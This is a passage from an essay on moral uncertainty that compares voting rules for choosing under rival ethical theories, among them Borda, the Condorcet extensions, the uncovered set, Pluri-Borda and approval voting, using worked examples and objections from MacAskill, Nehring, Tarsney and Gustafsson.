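Broad rules satisfy Contraction Consistency, because the scores don't depend on which options are available. MacAskill worries that these rules can ignore overwhelming agreement. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that ranks A above B and 1% in one that ranks B above A. Choosing A seems obvious, but a broad rule can favour B. This happens if, for example, 0.5% of all conceivable options, by size, lie between A and B on the first theory and 50% do on the second. The differences in Borda score are then about 0.01 and 1. Weighted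 by credence, they come to about 0.0099 in favour of A and 0.01 in favour of B, so B wins. MacAskill told Muehlhauser that results like this seem wrong to him, as if one were "'faking' cardinality where there is none".

A Narrow rule gets this right when A and B are the only options, but it can fail when there are more. If we add 99 options of equal size that the first theory ranks below both and the second ranks between them, A outscores B by two units on the first theory, and B outscores A by 200 on the second. Weighted by credence, B wins by 200 to 198. The charge of faking cardinality therefore applies to both versions, although the problem is easier to see in Broad.

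MacAskill and colleagues prefer Narrow rules, though they say they are not confident. One reason is that incomparability spreads less easily under a Narrow rule, because a theory that can't compare certain options need not cause problems in decisions where those options are absent. The other is that people can use a Narrow rule. To apply a Broad rule, Sophie would have to know roughly what share of all conceivable options is worse than flicking a switch according to each of her theories, and they doubt that anyone could know this. They accept that someone who finds Contraction Consistency compelling could reasonably prefer a Broad rule. Choosing Narrow rules leaves them more exposed to Tarsney's objection, since putting up a railing can change the sizes of the options.

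## Is there a voting rule that escapes the problem at an acceptable cost?

Doing nothing beats each of Sophie's other two options by 60% to 40%. This makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. Condorcet argued that such an option should win, and Condorcet extensions always pick it, so under any of them Sophie should do nothing. Splitting the flick doesn't change this, because doing nothing beats each of the two flicks by the same margin, and the railing, the gag and the insult make no difference either.

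MacAskill and colleagues compare Condorcet extensions and the Borda rule to two ways of judging a tennis tournament. One player beats everybody, but always in a tiebreak in the final set. Another loses to her by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet extension picks the first player and the Borda rule picks the second. MacAskill and colleagues say it isn't obvious which is right for moral uncertainty. Doing nothing is like the first player, and flicking is like the second because it loses narrowly to doing nothing but beats pushing by 70 points.

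### Cycles, and Jane's four options

A cycle like Jason's, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, has no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet extension needs another way to choose. The simplest is the Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. C's worst defeat is by 20 points, and A's and B's are by 40, so Jason should hire C. Exact copies don't affect this method, but Nehring notes that other clones can.

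Two more elaborate rules are independent of clones in general. Tideman's Ranked Pairs goes through the pairwise victories from largest margin to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. Markus Schulze's method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its smallest margin. Both also choose C for Jason.

Voting theory therefore does have rules that survive splitting. MacAskill and colleagues reject them all because they violate Updating Consistency, the condition that more credence in a theory must not make the result worse by that theory's lights. Their example is Jane, a military commander who has to get aid to a distant town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, killing 10 civilians (A). She can bomb an ammunition factory, killing 10 engineers, after which 10 soldiers on each side die in the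 fighting (B). She can go in moderately armed, at a cost of 25 soldiers on each side (C), or heavily armed, at a cost of 5 of her own soldiers and all 100 of the enemy's (D). Her credences are:

- 31.25% in utilitarianism, which ranks A > B > C > D
- 18.75% in a partialist consequentialism that ignores the deaths of enemy soldiers, which ranks D > A > B > C
- 18.75% in a mild non-consequentialism, which ranks D > A > C > B
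- 25% in a moderate non-consequentialism, which ranks B > C > D > A
- 6.25% in a thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, which ranks C > D > B > A

Jane then hears new arguments for the last theory and raises her credence in it to 25%, lowering the others in proportion.

| Comparison | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | +37.5 | +10 |
| A over C | +37.5 | +10 |
| D over A | +37.5 | +50 |
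| B over C | +50 | +20 |
| B over D | +12.5 | −10 |
| C over D | +25 | +40 |

Before the change, D's worst defeat is by 25 points, compared with 37.5 for A and B and 50 for C, so the Simpson–Kramer method picks D. Afterwards, D's worst defeat is by 40 points and B's is by only 10, so it picks B. (A footnote in the book gets two of the later defeats wrong, but not the winner.) Schulze's method and Ranked Pairs also switch from D to B. All three methods do this even though the theory that gained credence ranks D above B, and D now beats B head to head. The Borda rule switches from A, which that theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

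Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism ranks C first, but extra credence in it helps B. The extra credence makes D lose to C by a larger margin, which rules D out. C can't take D's place because it still loses to B by 20 points.

No Condorcet extension can avoid this altogether. For elections, the corresponding requirement is participation, which says that no voter should get a worse result by voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet extension satisfies participation with four or more options and at least 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) lowered the number of voters to 12, using a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. With four options and at most 11 voters, the program found a Condorcet extension that satisfies participation, but credences needn't divide into 11 or fewer equal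 shares. Moulin also showed that the Simpson–Kramer method satisfies participation with three options, given a fixed way of breaking ties. This doesn't help much here, because splitting an option turns three options into four.

Assigning sizes to options doesn't give the Borda rule a clear advantage on Updating Consistency. The rule satisfies this condition as long as the sizes stay the same when credences change, but under the measure that worked best for Sophie's two flicks, the sizes can change.

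Nehring has a separate objection to Schulze's method. Suppose three options beat one another in a cycle by 30 points each, while a fourth beats one of them by 14 points and loses to the other two by 10. Schulze's method picks the fourth because its defeats are the smallest, although it loses to most of its rivals. Yet a suitable lottery among the first three has a larger expected margin against every option on the list than the fourth option does.

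### The uncovered set

Tarsney proposes a Condorcet extension that can count several options as appropriate. Option A covers option B if A beats B, A beats everything that B beats, and everything that beats A also beats B. The appropriate options are those in the McKelvey uncovered set, which contains every option that no other option covers.

Doing nothing covers both of Sophie's other options, so it is the only one left. An exact copy of an option beats and loses to the same rivals as the original, so adding it can't change which of the other options are covered. A slightly worse copy also has the same results against those rivals, and the original covers it. The rule also doesn't need sizes, because it considers only which option wins each comparison, not the margin.

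Before Jane changes her credences, B covers C, and the uncovered set is A, B and D. Afterwards, A covers B, and the uncovered set is A, C and D. C is the favourite of the theory that gained credence, and B is its third choice, so the change is an improvement according to that theory. Tarsney says that his rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection, and it does avoid it in this case.

If the appropriate options are the uncovered ones, raising one's credence in a theory can make its top-ranked option inappropriate. Suppose someone has 35% credence in a theory that ranks A > B > C, 20% in one that ranks B > C > A, 35% in one that ranks C > A > B and 10% in one that ranks B > A > C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three options are uncovered. If she raises her credence in the last theory to 28%, the others fall proportionally to 28%, 16% and 28%. A now beats both B and C by 56% to 44%,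 so it is the only uncovered option, and B, which the last theory ranks first, is no longer appropriate.

Whether the result is worse by that theory's standards depends on how one compares sets, since the theory's best and worst options have both gone. Brandt and colleagues prove that no set-valued Condorcet extension satisfies participation in general if voters judge a set by its best member, or if they judge it by its worst. The limits are 17 and 14 voters, respectively. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* points out that some set-valued Condorcet extensions escape Moulin's result if one set counts as better than another only when each of its members is at least as good as every member of the other. By that standard, changing from A, B and C to A alone doesn't make the result worse.

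The larger drawback is indecision. In any cycle of three options, none covers another, so the rule allows Jason to hire any of the applicants. Because the rule ignores the margins, it can also keep very poor options in the set. Suppose someone has 49% credence in a theory that ranks A > B > C, 49% in one that ranks C > A > B and 2% in one that ranks B > C > A. She has 98% credence that A is better than B. But B beats C by 51% to 49% and C beats A by the same margin, so B is uncovered and she may choose it.

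A maximal lottery, which Nehring also considers, takes the margins into account without being sensitive to clones. It gives each option a probability such that the lottery's expected margin over every option is at least zero. If someone splits an option into exact copies, the copies can share its probability. In the last example, C gets 96% and A and B get 2% each. In Jason's case, B and C each get a 40% chance of being hired and A gets 20%, although MacAskill and colleagues think it obvious that C is the most appropriate choice. Nehring himself asks why a lottery should be better than the options it chooses between.

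### Weights from the theories' favourites

Nehring's own alternative, the Pluri-Borda rule, keeps the Borda rule's sum of margins but changes how much each comparison counts. A comparison with Y counts in proportion to the credence in theories that rank Y first:

score of X = sum over the other options Y of (credence in theories that rank Y first × margin of X over Y)

Sophie has 60% credence in theories that rank doing nothing first, 40% in a theory that ranks flicking first, and none in any theory that ranks pushing first.

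| Option | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (do nothing) | 60% | 40% × 20 = +8 |
| B (flick) | 40% | 60% × (−20) = −12 |
| C (push) | 0% | 60% × (−20) + 40% × (−70) = −40 |

Doing nothing wins. The size of pushing decided the case under MacAskill's repair, but here pushing has no influence on the other two options. Nehring defines the rule for rankings without ties, but it extends naturally to Sophie's two flicks if utilitarianism splits its 40% equally between them, which leaves the scores unchanged. Standing by and shouting an insult gets no weight, because every theory ranks standing by quietly above it. Julia should still call for a retrial, which scores about 22, compared with −2 for acquittal and −20 for conviction. Jane switches from D to C, which the theory that gained credence ranks first.

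These weights are much less arbitrary than a count of bodily movements. They depend only on rankings and credences, so the railing can't affect them. Nehring also proves that they are the only weights to satisfy two conditions: an option has no weight if every theory ranks some other option above it, and mixing two distributions of credence mixes the weights in the same proportions. If someone is certain of one theory, the first condition gives all the weight to that theory's favourite option. Any other distribution of credence is a mixture of such certainties, so by the second condition each option's weight is the total credence in the theories that rank it first.

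The weights still don't protect the rule against every clone. Suppose the switch can send the train down a left or a right side track, with a different worker on each, and Sophie's credences are:

- 52% in a theory that ranks doing nothing > left > right
- 24% in a theory that ranks left > right > doing nothing
- 24% in a theory that ranks right > left > doing nothing

If only the left track exists, doing nothing beats flicking left by 52% to 48%. With both tracks, doing nothing still beats each flick by 52% to 48%, but flicking left beats flicking right by 76% to 24%. The Pluri-Borda rule then chooses flicking left, with a score of 10.4 against 1.9 for doing nothing. The two flicks are clones, because every theory ranks them next to each other, and adding flicking right has made flicking left win. Nehring defends this kind of result by arguing that the third option is informative, since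 flicking left does much better against it than doing nothing does. That argument may be fair when theories disagree about which flick is better, but the Borda rule's defenders could say something similar about pushing.

The same example shows a worse problem. Suppose Sophie moves her 24% credence in the third theory to the second, which ranks flicking left higher than the third does. No theory now ranks flicking right first, so flicking right loses its weight, and doing nothing wins by 52% to 48%. Flicking left now loses because Sophie shifted credence to a theory that ranks it higher. MacAskill and colleagues exclude instant-runoff voting, which eliminates options one at a time, because it can fail in the same way, and they agree with voting theorists that this is a "devastating flaw". Nehring replies that the principle his rule violates is plausible only while the weights stay fixed, and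 that there can be good reasons for them to change. He doesn't claim that his weights are ideal. For someone who accepted the Borda rule because of how it responds to changes in credence, though, this flaw is worse than the one his weights remove.

### Approval voting

Approval voting, first proposed for moral uncertainty in 2024, scores each option by the total credence in theories on which it is acceptable. Splitting an option has no effect, because each part gets the same approvals as the whole. Adding an option doesn't change the scores of the others, provided each theory's standard of acceptability stays fixed. Under the same condition, the rule satisfies Updating Consistency. If option A is ahead of option B, more credence in a theory that ranks A above B can't put A behind, since A is acceptable on that theory whenever B is. Approval voting also works with theories on which some options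 are incomparable, as long as those theories determine whether each option is acceptable.

It therefore passes both of the tests that divide the other rules, but it needs information that a ranking doesn't contain. If only the top option of each of Sophie's theories counts as acceptable, doing nothing wins by 60% to 40%. If flicking the switch is also acceptable under sophisticated Kantianism, flicking wins by 70% to 60%. Sophisticated Kantianism ranks the options A > B > C in both cases.

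Many moral theories draw a line between permissible and impermissible acts, but a theory that requires the best available act approves only the option it ranks first. If all Julia's theories are like that, approval voting chooses the option most likely to be right, and she should convict an innocent man. If each theory approves its top two options instead, the retrial gets 100% approval, acquittal 65% and conviction 35%. A general formula could set the line, such as approving the top half of every ranking, but then splitting an option could move the line and the original problem would return. Approval voting also can't distinguish between two options on the same side of every theory's line, even if every theory ranks one above the other.

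### Choices that every theory regrets

Gustafsson's objection applies to all these rules except, in some cases, approval voting. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%. If it favours the first theory, she will have to choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option worth 4 on both. If it favours the second theory, she will face the same choice with the two theories' values swapped.

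With only two options, the Borda rule, the Condorcet extensions and the Pluri-Borda rule all pick whichever one the likelier theory prefers, which is the risky option in both cases. If a theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so before the argument arrives, the plan of always choosing the risky option has an expected value on that theory of 60% × 5 + 40% × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4, so these rules lead her to follow a plan that is worse on both theories than another she could have followed.

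It may seem odd that the stakes depend on which theory the argument favours. Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a separate chance event determines the stakes. In that version, the rule's plan is worth 5.3 on both theories, while always playing safe is worth 6.

She could avoid the problem by applying the Borda rule once, to whole plans, and then sticking to the winner. The safe plan scores 1, the two mixed plans score 0 and the risky plan scores −1. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the new argument when it came, and that nothing makes the earlier moment special. Another difficulty, closer to the original one, is that the safe plan wins only because the list includes the risky plan, which is worse than the safe plan on both theories. Without the risky plan, the other three tie.

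Approval voting can escape the problem if any option worth 4 or more counts as acceptable under both theories. The safe option then has 100% approval in both cases and the risky option has 60%. If only the best option counts as acceptable under each theory, approval voting fails like the other rules. Gustafsson argues that the result is nearly forced for any rule that doesn't compare values across theories, because such a rule can use only the facts that two theories disagree about two options and that one theory is slightly more likely. But approval voting can also use each theory's line between acceptable and unacceptable options.

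Gustafsson assumes that the gaps between options have sizes on each theory. On a merely ordinal theory, the figures 3.4 and 4 are meaningless, so the argument works only if the theory can rank the two plans without them. Some merely ordinal theories can. Suppose a Kantian would not accept even the smallest risk of murder to avoid a lie, and that on his theory the safe option is a lie, while the risky option is a failure to aid in one case and a murder in the other. He can rank the safe plan above the risky one without saying how much worse murder is than lying. If the rival theory ranks the plans the same way, the Borda rule still leads to the risky plan, which both theories rank below the safe one.
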